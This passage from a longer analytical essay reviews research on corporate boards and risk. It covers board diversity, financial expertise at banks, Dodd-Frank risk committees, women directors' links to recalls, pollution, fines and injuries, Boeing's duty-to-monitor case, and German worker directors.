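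Suppose each director estimates how much a product launch would earn. The estimates are right on average, but each has an error with a standard deviation of $20 million. The board launches the product if the average estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the like-minded board has a 29 percent chance of launching a product that would lose $10 million, and the varied board has a 23 percent chance. Their chances of rejecting a product that would earn $10 million are also 29 and 23 percent. If half the proposals are of each kind, both boards launch half of all proposals. The varied board therefore makes fewer mistakes without being more cautious.

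Adding directors who think alike does little to reduce the variance. With r = 0.8, the variance is still 0.80s² with a hundred directors, whereas two directors with r = 0.4 bring it down to 0.70s². Averaging also cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all nine directors overestimate the product's earnings by $10 million, their average is also $10 million too high.

Boards don't always weigh opinions equally. If the chief executive's opinion counts for as much as the other eight combined, the varied board's variance rises from 0.47s² to 0.57s². This fits research cited by Berger and colleagues, which found that firms with powerful chief executives have more variable share returns and that groups place less extreme bets than individuals.

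Variety among directors makes a board more cautious if every director has a veto. Suppose a board has nine directors, each with a 90 percent chance of approving a launch. The board will approve 90 percent of launches if the directors always agree, but only 39 percent if their opinions are independent. A company that wants varied directors to make it more careful therefore also has to consider its voting rules.

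### Steadier shares and bolder research

*Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker, 2018) tests the effect of board diversity with an index that combines characteristics of directors such as gender, age, ethnicity and education. Firms with more diverse boards had less volatile share prices and performed better.

Stable firms may find it easier to attract varied directors. Bernile and colleagues therefore used as an instrument the diversity of potential directors who lived outside the firm's area but a nonstop flight from its headquarters. They conclude that diversity itself lowered volatility. The instrument is more convincing than a plain correlation, but good flight connections also bring a firm closer to customers, lenders and investors. If those contacts steady its business, the estimate wrongly attributes some of their effect to the board.

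Most of the fall in volatility came from how the firms financed themselves. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2018), an association of investment professionals, firms with diverse boards borrowed less, paid higher dividends and changed their policies less from year to year, but spent more on research. Borrowing less is enough to make a firm's share price less volatile, so the lower volatility does not show that these firms avoided dangerous products.

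No single characteristic accounted for the result. This counts against an explanation based on tastes, because if women's caution were responsible, gender alone should have predicted much of the effect. Averaging would explain the steadier policies, but not why the typical level of debt was lower or the typical research budget higher. Diverse boards may therefore also have had different knowledge or monitored managers more closely.

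The link with volatility was stronger at firms that spent heavily on research and weaker when markets were uncertain. The CFA Institute explains the weaker link by saying that a board sometimes needs to act quickly in a turbulent market, and weighing many views takes too long.

Patent data also suggest that diverse boards do more than moderate decisions. An, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Innovation*, found that firms with diverse boards explored more unfamiliar technologies and produced more of the most-cited patents as well as more uncited ones. Independent boards, by contrast, were associated with more patents in familiar fields. Differences in directors' professions mattered most, and the benefit was larger at firms with complex operations. This suggests that directors' knowledge matters, since a board with an engineer, a doctor and a lawyer may recognize promising ideas that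 a board of bankers would miss. But firms that already explore new fields may recruit directors from more professions, so the link does not prove that the directors caused the exploration.

A firm can do bolder research and still have steadier results overall. If it runs 25 equally large and unrelated projects, its average result varies one-fifth as much as the result of a single project. This protects shareholders from ordinary failures, but a single project could still cause a catastrophe that harms the public, and starting more such projects makes a catastrophe more likely.

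### How expertise can increase risk

Directors who understand a risk may take more of it rather than less. A director who can't tell good complex investments from bad ones may refuse them all, while an expert will accept those that look worthwhile. Knowledge can also help directors find risks that benefit shareholders at other people's expense.

Suppose a bank has $90 million from depositors and $10 million from shareholders. It can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $12 million or lose $20 million, for an average loss of $4 million. The shareholders can lose only their $10 million, so they gain $1 million on average. Depositors, or the government that insures them, lose $5 million on average. An expert director who serves the shareholders may vote for the investment because the director understands these payoffs.

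*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) studied US banks around the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk, measured by both balance sheets and share prices. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis but much worse once it came. The evidence did not support the idea that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they proposed. Minton and colleagues conclude that the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

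Banks may instead have recruited experts because they already planned to enter complicated businesses, in which case the experts would not have caused the strategy.

Other research makes expertise look more protective. Berger and colleagues cite Fich and Fernandes (2009), who found that financial firms without financially experienced outside directors were more likely to fail during the crisis. They also cite Dionne and Triki (2005), who found that directors with financial knowledge improved firms' hedging, the use of contracts that offset possible losses. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Minton and colleagues, because a bank can lose a great deal of its shareholders' money without failing. Expert directors might approve larger risks and still be better at preventing the bank from failing.

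The kind of expertise probably matters too. A former trader knows how to make money from a complicated bond, while a former risk manager knows how such bonds go wrong. Similarly, AI safety expertise on a developer's board is different from expertise in building AI.

### Why 193 studies do not settle the question

The wider literature on women directors and risk is very mixed, even among studies of similar banks. *Could "Lehman Sisters" reduce bank risk-taking?* found that women were associated with a clear reduction in risk once a board had at least three of them. This fits the idea of critical mass, that colleagues may ignore one or two women but not a larger group. Birindelli and colleagues studied 215 listed banks in 40 countries over nearly the same years and found almost the reverse. Having more women on the board was associated with lower risk only at financially sound banks, and this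 link disappeared once there were three.

Maxfield and Wang (2024), in *Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms*, combined 193 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of earlier results. Overall, firms with more women directors had lower risk, but the link depended on the kind of risk:

| Kind of risk | Link with more women directors |
|---|---|
| Stock market risk, such as volatility | Lower risk |
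| Poor disclosure and misconduct | Lower risk |
| Operational risk, such as variable profits | No clear link |
| Venturing risk, such as research and acquisitions | No clear link |

Firms with more women directors do not spend less on research and acquisitions, which is another reason to doubt that these directors reduce risk simply because they dislike it. Maxfield and Wang conclude that women directors reduce risk mainly through closer monitoring, which prevents misconduct and poor disclosure without discouraging investment.

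A meta-analysis reduces error due to chance but keeps any bias the studies share. Suppose women directors have no effect on risk, but safer firms appoint more women, so studies tend to find a coefficient of −0.10. One study with a standard error of 0.05 would barely reach statistical significance. Averaging 193 independent studies of the same size would reduce the standard error to about 0.004. The combined estimate would still be close to −0.10 and would look almost certain, even though the true effect was zero.

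This is a realistic worry, because the negative correlation in Sila and colleagues' data disappeared when they compared each firm with itself over time. The evidence for the role of monitoring has the same weakness. A well-run firm may appoint more women, publish clearer accounts and have a steadier share price, and a statistical model could then make it seem that the women improved the accounts and that the clearer accounts steadied the share price. More correlational studies would make the average estimate more precise without removing this bias. A meta-analysis limited to studies of boards that had to change for outside reasons would be more informative but would have far fewer studies to combine.

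## Board risk committees in banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, US law began to require risk committees at large banks. These committees are the closest tested counterpart to a safety committee at an AI developer, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Lawmakers wanted them to make banks safer, whereas independence rules and gender quotas had other main purposes. The rule also applied to firms whose failures hurt depositors, borrowers and taxpayers as well as shareholders. Banks that had to create a committee did not become measurably safer than banks that already had one. However, banks with stronger risk staff came through the crisis better than others.

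### What the law required

The commission that investigated the financial crisis for Congress blamed "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many major financial firms (quoted in Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*). The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 originally required publicly traded banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The Federal Reserve completed its detailed rules in March 2014, which also required groups with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. The larger groups had until January 2015 to comply and the others until July 2015.

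The risk committee had to be separate, so a bank could no longer leave risk oversight to its audit committee. The systems the committee oversaw had to keep risk staff independent and link risk controls to how the bank paid its staff. But the rule did not give the committee or the chief risk officer a veto over particular loans or trades.

### Banks that had to change and banks that did not

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that either requirement affected bank risk. Their working paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), describes the analysis, which began with 94 listed banks that had at least $3 billion in assets at some point between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 52 were above the $10 billion threshold both when the Act passed and in mid-2014. When the Act passed, 38 of the 52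 already had a risk committee, and 19 of the 23 banks above $50 billion already had a chief risk officer.

The study used difference-in-differences to compare the banks that had to change with those that already complied. Both groups faced the rest of the Act, including stress tests and limits on trading with the bank's own money. The comparison removes the effects of those rules if those effects were equally strong in both groups. Because banks had nearly five years to comply, the study left out the years between the Act and each affected bank's compliance. If a bank created its committee in 2012, its "before" period ended in 2010 and its "after" period began in 2013.

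The study's main measure of risk was the volatility of daily share returns. It also measured tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Other tests used the estimated chance of default within a year and the amount of derivatives trading. The table shows average daily volatility before and after the change.

| Banks | Before | After | Change |
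|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a risk committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |
| Had to create one | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |

Volatility fell by 0.4 points less at the banks that had to create a committee, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusting for size, profits, capital and other characteristics reduced the difference to 0.1 points.

The working paper cites the fall in both groups as "strong evidence of risk reduction" after the Act. Most of that fall was a recovery from the crisis. Without 2008 and 2009, the adjusted fall shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.2. The rest could have come from other parts of the Act or from calmer markets. The study can't separate the two because it has no comparison group of similar banks that the Act didn't cover. New committees are an unlikely cause, because banks that already had committees improved at least as much.

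Surprisingly, volatility at the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer rose by 0.4 points relative to the others, or 23 percent of the median bank's volatility. But four banks are too few for a reliable estimate, and the increase disappeared when the crisis years were excluded. Volatility had jumped more during the crisis at banks that already had a risk officer, so it had further to fall afterward, which made the other four look worse by comparison.

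Balasubramanyan and colleagues also used regression discontinuity to compare banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold. They included banks with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion and again found no significant effect. They could not run the same test for risk officers because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

The published study extended the data to 2018 and added bad loans as a measure of risk. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, Balasubramanyan and colleagues ran 120 versions of their tests. They found a significant reduction in risk in 3 percent of them, a significant increase in 14 percent, and no significant effect in the remaining 83 percent.

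### What the null result leaves open

The estimates rule out a very large fall in volatility but not a modest one. The working paper's adjusted estimate for committees has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 percent below the median bank's volatility to 20 percent above it.

The evidence on tail risk, which is closer to what a safety committee is for, is less precise. For committees that stood alone, met quarterly and had an independent chair, the interval ran from a fall of about 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. The median bank's tail risk was 3.6 percent, so a new committee could have cut it by nearly a third without the study detecting the change. The threshold test is weaker still, with at most 75 yearly observations. Its interval for daily volatility runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of 0.6, compared with a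 median of 1.7 percent. Annual stress tests also began at $10 billion, so any difference at that threshold could not be attributed to the committee alone.

One measure did suggest a benefit. The estimated chance of default fell by about 0.2 percentage points at banks that had to create a committee meeting those requirements, relative to other banks. The average across the whole sample was 0.6 percent. The working paper's conclusion dismisses this result, saying it disappears when the crisis years are excluded, but its tables still show a fall of about the same size. However, an unadjusted comparison shows the opposite, and with so many tests, a few favorable results are likely to appear by chance.

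The study may also underestimate the effect because of its comparison group. In Stulz and colleagues' data, the share of large banks with a risk committee rose from 29 percent in 2005 to 61 percent in 2010, so many of the banks that "already complied" had probably created their committees during the study's "before" period. If committees reduce risk, these new committees would have made the comparison banks safer too, and difference-in-differences would subtract that improvement from the estimated effect.

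The study also excluded banks that failed or were acquired, so it compares how much the share prices of surviving banks moved, not how often banks collapsed or how much they harmed others.

Government supervision also makes the result harder to interpret. Examiners were already watching every bank in the study, and Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) suggest that banks take less risk when supervisors pay them more attention. A committee may add little where examiners already ask for the same reports and challenge the same decisions. In an industry without examiners, a committee might matter more, but managers could also ignore it more easily.

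Some banks may have created committees only on paper. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check how often a committee met and whether its chair was independent, but they could not objectively judge whether its members understood risk management. They also counted any executive with "risk" in the job title as a risk officer. The average number of times banks used the word "risk" in their annual statements to shareholders nearly doubled between 2005 and 2015, but it did not rise significantly more at the banks that had to change.

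Even a perfectly measured effect of zero would apply only to banks that had not created a risk committee by 2010. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) suggests that the banks with the most to gain from a committee may already have had one.

### Why an active committee may not lower risk

Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee makes sure the rest of the board can trust the bank's measures of risk, as an audit committee does for its accounts. A bank that mainly makes ordinary loans can judge its risks from its accounts and may not need a separate committee, but one that trades derivatives relies on complicated forecasts that its accountants do not produce. In 2006, before the law required committees, the banks that had them were typically larger and more complex and held less capital.

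A risk committee that does its job well can lead a bank to take more risk, because the board can leave less room for error in the bank's loss estimates. Suppose a trading bank estimates that its losses will stay below $100 million on 99 days out of 100. The directors think the estimate could be wrong by 25 percent, so the true figure might be $125 million, the most they will accept. A risk committee then checks the calculations and convinces the board that the error is at most 10 percent. The board can now let the bank take more risk until the estimate reaches about $113 million, and still keep the true figure within $125 million.

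Committees that restrain some banks and reassure others could therefore leave average risk almost unchanged.

In the published version of the paper, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) confirm that banks did not become safer after the Act forced them to create committees. Banks that had created them voluntarily had lower risk by some measures, especially if more committee members had expertise in risk. Their tail risk was lower, but their overall volatility was higher. The 2022 version found no fall in risk in either group, so the favorable result seems to depend on the sample and methods. Banks that choose to create a risk committee may also be becoming more careful in other ways.

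To learn what the committees do, one of the researchers interviewed 19 committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks. All 18 chairs who answered a question about their main contact at the firm named the chief risk officer. Some also spoke to staff below that officer to check whether the answers matched. None of the chairs whose boards had formed a committee because of the Act would have returned its work to the audit committee. Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees actively monitor managers rather than merely approving their proposals.

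The chairs had reason to describe their own committees favorably, and they represented only 19 of the 203 firms on the researchers' list. They said their committees rarely disagreed with managers about risk policy, with an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Several said that managers consulted them and resolved problems before meetings, but a committee that usually defers to managers would report the same thing.

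The banks' risk committees spent about half their time on regulation. Members prepared for inspections, dealt with the findings of earlier ones and, at some banks, worked on stress tests. One chair complained that regulators sometimes directed attention to less risky areas. A mandate can therefore leave a committee little time to look for risks that nobody has raised yet.

### Banks with stronger risk staff

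Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied how much standing risk staff had instead of only whether a bank had them. They examined 72 listed banking groups that held 78 percent of the assets of the US banking system in 2007, and combined six facts about each into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was a senior executive
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives
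- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A bank can have a chief risk officer who lacks real influence. From 1995 to 2010, banks had a chief risk officer in 81 percent of yearly observations, but the officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only 21 percent of observations. In 69 percent, no independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance.

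Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher had about 11 percent lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over the longer period, and found that an increase of the same size went with 13 percent lower tail risk. By contrast, Stulz and colleagues found that large banks that merely had a risk committee in 2006 were no safer in the crisis than those without one.

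This is weaker evidence of causation than the Dodd-Frank study, because no law made these banks strengthen their risk staff. A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and give its risk officer a senior position. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered the worst losses in the 1998 Russian debt crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks. A lasting attitude to risk may therefore have shaped both their losses and controls.

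Comparing each bank with itself over time does not remove the effect of a change in strategy. A new chief executive might, for example, sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also used an instrumental variable, the amount by which other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The results held, but banks of similar size also tend to have similar businesses and supervisors, which could affect their later risk directly. The researchers say it is very difficult to separate the effect of risk staff from that of a bank's changing appetite for risk.

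It is also unclear which part of the index matters. During the crisis, an experienced and active committee was the part mainly associated with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans, while a better-paid risk officer was associated with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither part was significantly associated with tail risk when the study compared each bank with itself at different times.

### Authority, information and pay

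A chief risk officer's power depends partly on who can dismiss them. An officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone can more safely bring the directors bad news. Stulz and colleagues examined the risk committee charters of three large banks as they stood in January 2020. At Bank of America, the committee approved the appointment and removal of the chief risk officer. At Huntington Bancshares, the committee appointed and removed the officer and approved their pay. At JPMorgan, the officer reported to both the committee and the chief executive.

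Reporting lines also affect what directors learn. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who found that banks had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, but that returns did not differ between banks with and without a risk committee. The finding is a correlation too, but it fits with the committee chairs' emphasis on speaking to the risk officer directly.

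Pay matters because bonuses can reward the risks that the committee is supposed to prevent. Suppose a trader can make a bet that earns the bank $10 million in 19 years out of 20 and loses $300 million in the other. The bank loses an average of $5.5 million a year. But if the trader receives 5 percent of each year's profit and pays nothing back after a loss, the trader makes an average of $475,000 a year. The power to delay or reduce the bonus lets a risk officer weaken that incentive, which a written warning alone would leave in place.

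The officer's pay may indicate rank. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the total paid to top executives. High pay could also make an officer reluctant to upset the chief executive, so it matters who sets the pay and whether it rises with the profits from risky business.

Appointing a chief risk officer without enough authority may even do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks used more derivatives after hiring chief risk officers. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks because they have already done something responsible. For example, a trader might worry less about a dangerous position once someone else is responsible for checking it.

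The Dodd-Frank studies tested the effect of requiring banks to add a risk committee or a risk officer. They did not test a requirement to give every risk officer protection from dismissal, direct access to directors and a say in traders' bonuses. The evidence that these powers make a bank safer comes from banks that chose to grant them.

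## Harm to outsiders and directors who represent them

Most of the studies so far measured risk to a firm's investors. Others have measured product recalls, toxic waste, fines and workplace injuries, which are closer to the harm a firm does to everyone else. Firms with more women directors generally do better on these measures, but few of the studies can show that the directors caused this. Two studies of independent directors and workplace injuries used the same American reforms and reached opposite conclusions. Delaware law requires boards to watch for grave dangers, but courts rarely question boards' decisions. The best study of directors elected by workers found no effect on wages.

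### Recalls of dangerous medical products

A company that learns that its heart valves are defective must decide whether and how soon to recall them. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 listed medical-product firms in the United States from 2002 to 2013. The Food and Drug Administration sorts recalls into three classes, from life-threatening defects to minor ones. The study compared each firm's recall decisions over time as the share of women on its board changed.

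When that share rose by one standard deviation, firms began the most serious recalls 16 days sooner and made 30 percent more of the minor ones, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study. That is about three extra minor recalls per firm over the whole period. Serious recalls seemed to become faster only when a board had at least two women. The University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women announced serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a reduction of 35 percent. This implies that all-male boards took about 80 days.

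Recall speed is a nearly direct measure of harm avoided. If a faulty pump injures one patient a week, recalling it 28 days sooner spares four people. The extra minor recalls are harder to interpret, because they could mean that a firm hides fewer defects or that it makes more of them. Wowak and colleagues adjusted for product quality and, since firms can easily avoid minor recalls, concluded that boards with more women follow the rules more strictly.

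The figures on speed cover only defects that a firm eventually recalled, so they leave out any defect a company kept secret. No law forced these firms to appoint women, so a change of leadership could have led to both the new directors and the faster recalls. The study used an instrumental variable and matched firms, which makes its result more believable than a plain correlation but less believable than evidence from a mandate would be.

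### Pollution and scores for pollution

Liu (2018) found in *Are women greener?* that firms with more women directors also face fewer environmental lawsuits. Liu's sample covered 1,893 lawsuits against S&P 1500 firms from 2000 to 2015, according to the University of Adelaide's *Research finds gender diverse boards are greener* (2018). The effect is small. Each additional woman on the board reduced a firm's average exposure to lawsuits by 1.5 percent, or about $3.1 million on an average lawsuit of $204 million, according to HR Career's *Green help from board balance*. Liu compared similar firms and checked for reverse causation, but did not use a mandated change in board composition. Lawsuits also depend on whether anyone notices the pollution and can afford to sue.

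American factories above a certain size must report their toxic waste to the Environmental Protection Agency, and *The Eco Gender Gap in Boardrooms* (Hsu, Li and Pan, 2023) followed 4,699 of these plants, owned by 627 firms, from 2002 to 2021. A rise of 8.6 percentage points in the share of women directors was associated with 2.5 percent less toxic waste, or about 32,000 pounds a year at the average plant. Plants also adopted 7.3 percent more measures to prevent pollution, such as changing raw materials or stopping leaks. A later summary, *What Do Women Bring to the Boardroom?* (Hsu, Li and Pan, 2025), put the increase in these measures at 20 percent, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the method. Less waste does not always mean less exposure for neighbors, because a plant can treat or recycle much of the waste it produces.

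California's quota provides a better test of cause. Hsu and colleagues matched 50 Californian firms that had no women directors in 2018 with similar firms in other states. After the quota, the Californian firms' environmental scores rose more than those of the matched firms. They also rose relative to the scores of Californian firms that already had women directors, so another change in the state's laws or economy probably does not explain the result.

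But a data company calculates these scores partly from a firm's policies and commitments. A steelmaker that sets up a sustainability committee and publishes a target may therefore get a higher score without cutting its emissions. Hsu and colleagues could test the quota's effect on actual waste at only 18 affected plants and 32 comparison plants. Waste fell more at the affected plants, but none of the 50 plants reported a new prevention measure during those years, so it is unclear how the new directors would have reduced the waste.

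Research on European emissions has the same weakness. *Board gender diversity and emissions performance* (Shakil, Pollestad and colleagues, 2025) studied 463 large firms from 2016 to 2022. Emissions scores improved as women's share of board seats rose from about 22 to 35 percent, with little improvement below or above that range. The scores are percentiles that rank firms against one another, so if every firm halved its emissions, the average score would stay the same. The paper cites one study that comes closer to measuring real harm. Barroso and colleagues (2024) found that firms' carbon emissions fell relative to the size of their business after countries adopted diversity reforms.

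In 2022, South Korea began to require large listed companies to have at least one director of each sex. In *Do Female Directors Drive Corporate Social Responsibility Performance?*, Wang and Lee (2025) used difference-in-differences and found that appointing one woman to an all-male board raised a company's social-responsibility score, especially at firms with weak governance. Companies belonging to chaebols, the family-controlled groups that dominate the Korean economy, hardly responded, which Wang and Lee see as symbolic compliance. Because of the mandate, the study is better evidence of causation than most of the environmental studies, but a social-responsibility score is a poor measure of whether anyone suffered less harm.

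### Fines for bank misconduct

Arnaboldi, Casu and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Diversity and Bank Misconduct*, studied fines that American regulators imposed on European banks. A bank's political connections may protect it from punishment at home, but its directors have little influence over American regulators. The 146 fines imposed between 2008 and 2018 all went to 13 of the 83 listed banks in the sample. The offenses included money laundering, market manipulation and breaches of economic sanctions.

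A rise of 10 percentage points in women's share of board seats was associated with about 12 percent fewer fines. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24 percent fewer to 2 percent more, so the main result narrowly misses statistical significance. The study reports a saving of $7.48 million a year from a 1.6-point rise, the average yearly change. That rise predicts 2 percent fewer fines, and the average fine was $365 million, so the reported saving applies to a bank that receives one fine a year. The average bank in the sample received 0.18 fines a year, which reduces the saving to about $1.4 million.

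The presence of women directors was not significantly linked to fines at the largest quarter of the banks. Fines are also hard to attribute to the current board, because regulators often impose them years after the offense, when new directors have joined. Arnaboldi and colleagues reply that the current board still deals with the regulators and affects the outcome. If so, fewer fines may partly reflect better negotiation rather than better conduct.

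The link between women directors and fines strengthened starting two years after countries adopted diversity reforms. This evidence is closer to a quasi-experiment, but it includes only 13 fined banks, so a few cases could drive the result. Casu, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *Bank Misconduct, Board Diversity and CEO Turnover*, found that banks were more likely to dismiss their chief executives after a fine, but that having women directors made no apparent difference. If women directors reduce misconduct, they probably do not do so by punishing chief executives.

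### Workplace injuries

Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used the 2003 American rules on board independence to study workplace injuries (*How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). Their sample had 377 firms, 88 of which had to move to an independent board, and almost 35,000 yearly observations of workplaces from 1996 to 2008 (*Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*, Safety+Health). Relative to other firms, injuries and illnesses at the affected firms fell by 9 percent of the average rate. The probability that a workplace broke federal safety rules fell by 17 percent of its average.

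The affected firms spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. The gains occurred mostly at firms with many long-term investors known for favoring good treatment of employees. Guo and Wang infer that independent directors protected workers mainly where the largest shareholders wanted them to.

Before the reform, however, the affected firms had about 4.4 more cases a year per 100 workers than the others, and injury rates were falling across American industry. If injuries fell by 20 percent everywhere, a workplace with 12.4 cases per 100 workers would improve by about 0.9 cases more than one with 8. If the average rate was about 10, that difference alone would produce the whole 9 percent.

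*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper on the same reforms presented at an accounting conference in 2022, found that injuries increased at firms that moved to independent boards. These firms also became less likely to link executives' pay to safety. The paper suggests that outside directors may care more about this year's profits and so tolerate cuts in safety spending. The two studies reach different findings about independent directors, but in both, injuries and the use of safety-linked pay moved in opposite directions.

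Women directors may help here too. *Corporate boards with more women in positions of power lead to safer workplaces* (Roddel, 2025) describes a study of 266 firms from 2002 to 2011 in which firms with more women on the board had fewer accidents. The link was stronger where women held powerful positions on important committees. The researchers found the same result for directors from racial and ethnic minorities, which suggests that any benefit may come from directors having an outsider's view rather than from something particular to women. This study did not use a mandate either.

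Few of these studies combine a direct measure of harm with a convincing test of cause:

| Study | Outcome | How close to real harm | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wang | Injuries | Direct | Moderate, but another study contradicts it |
| Wowak and colleagues | Speed of serious recalls | Close | Limited |
| Hsu and colleagues | Toxic waste | Close | Weak; few plants in the quota test |
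| Hsu and colleagues | Environmental scores | Distant | Moderate |
| Wang and Lee | Social-responsibility scores | Distant | Moderate |
| Arnaboldi and colleagues | Misconduct fines | Indirect | Limited |
| Liu | Environmental lawsuits | Indirect | Weak |
| Shakil and colleagues | Emissions scores | Distant | Weak |

An accurate count of injuries can fail to reveal the greatest dangers. NACD, an American association of company directors, gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. The standard injury statistics had looked good even though the danger was extreme. A board can track falls and burns from year to year because they happen often, but a major explosion may never have happened before. A board can therefore get managers to reduce ordinary injuries while a catastrophe becomes more likely.

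### Boeing and the duty to monitor

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a wrong reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Most of Boeing's directors were independent, but no board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, and the chief executive also chaired the board.

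Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware for neglecting safety. They relied on a duty to monitor that the state's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. In either case, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Most of these claims fail before trial.

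*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for the most important risks. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report to it on the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are "mission critical", as food safety is for a company that sells only food. The court did not count managers' dealings with government inspectors as monitoring by the board.

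The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Shareholders alleged that the board had no regular schedule for discussing safety, that managers reported on it only when they chose to, and that directors accepted managers' assurances after the first crash. The court had to assume at that early stage that the allegations were true, and it let the main claim against the directors proceed. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Shareholders bring such claims on the company's behalf, so the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the passengers' families had to sue separately.

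Like the business judgment rule, the duty to monitor concerns how directors inform themselves, not what they decide. Suppose a safety committee reads a report that a new, legal product has a 5 percent chance of killing a customer within a year. The committee questions the engineers for two hours, and the board then votes to launch. The directors have probably met their duty. If they had never asked about safety, they might have breached it, even though the product was just as dangerous.

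The duty is also strongest where a company might break the law. Directors may not knowingly allow this, even for profit. But in a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee an ordinary business risk. Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, so the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing had to monitor compliance with legal requirements. Directors of a company whose product is dangerous but barely regulated may be less likely to be held liable.

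Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019 and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. In January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. Nobody died. One accident is not enough to tell whether the committee had made Boeing's planes safer overall.

### Directors elected by workers

The directors in all these cases owed their seats to shareholders. Germany gives workers seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Workers elect a third of the members at companies with more than 500 employees, and half at companies with more than 2,000. Even when workers elect half, the shareholders' side can normally outvote them, because the chair usually comes from that side and can break a tie.

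In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) tested the effect of the one-third rule. Until 1994, the rule also applied to most stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees. A reform then exempted those formed after August 10, 1994, but kept the rule for most older ones. Two similar companies formed a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades. They compared corporations formed shortly before and after that date, and used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change then, to remove other differences between slightly older and younger firms.

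Jäger and colleagues found that corporations with worker directors built up more capital and outsourced less of their production. Wages and workers' share of the firm's income did not change noticeably, and there was no clear effect on profits or debt. Economists had often predicted that worker directors would instead discourage investment. Once owners have built a factory, they cannot easily get their money back, so workers with more power could demand a larger share of what it earns. Owners who expect this might not build the factory at all.

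This is much stronger causal evidence than most research on boards provides, because a cutoff date in a law determined which companies had worker directors. But it covers small German corporations and does not measure injuries or pollution. Workers might care more than shareholders do about a safe factory and still accept pollution that affects only the neighbors.

Worker directors with a third of the seats cannot win a vote by themselves. On a board of nine, three worker directors who oppose a plan need two of the six shareholder directors to join them, so they change the result only when the shareholders' side is divided. The supervisory board also doesn't normally set wages, which German firms often negotiate with unions, and elected works councils already give employees a say in many workplace matters. Worker directors may still give the board information that executives would not, and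 the rise in investment could reflect better communication between the two sides.

In their study of banks, Arnaboldi and colleagues found no significant link between employee representatives and misconduct fines, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. A rise of 10 percentage points in employee representatives' share of board seats could mean anything from 26 percent fewer fines to 45 percent more. Firms laid off fewer people after Norway introduced its quota for women directors, even though these directors have no formal duty to represent workers, so a director's formal role may be a poor guide to whom the board protects.

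### Firms owned by foundations

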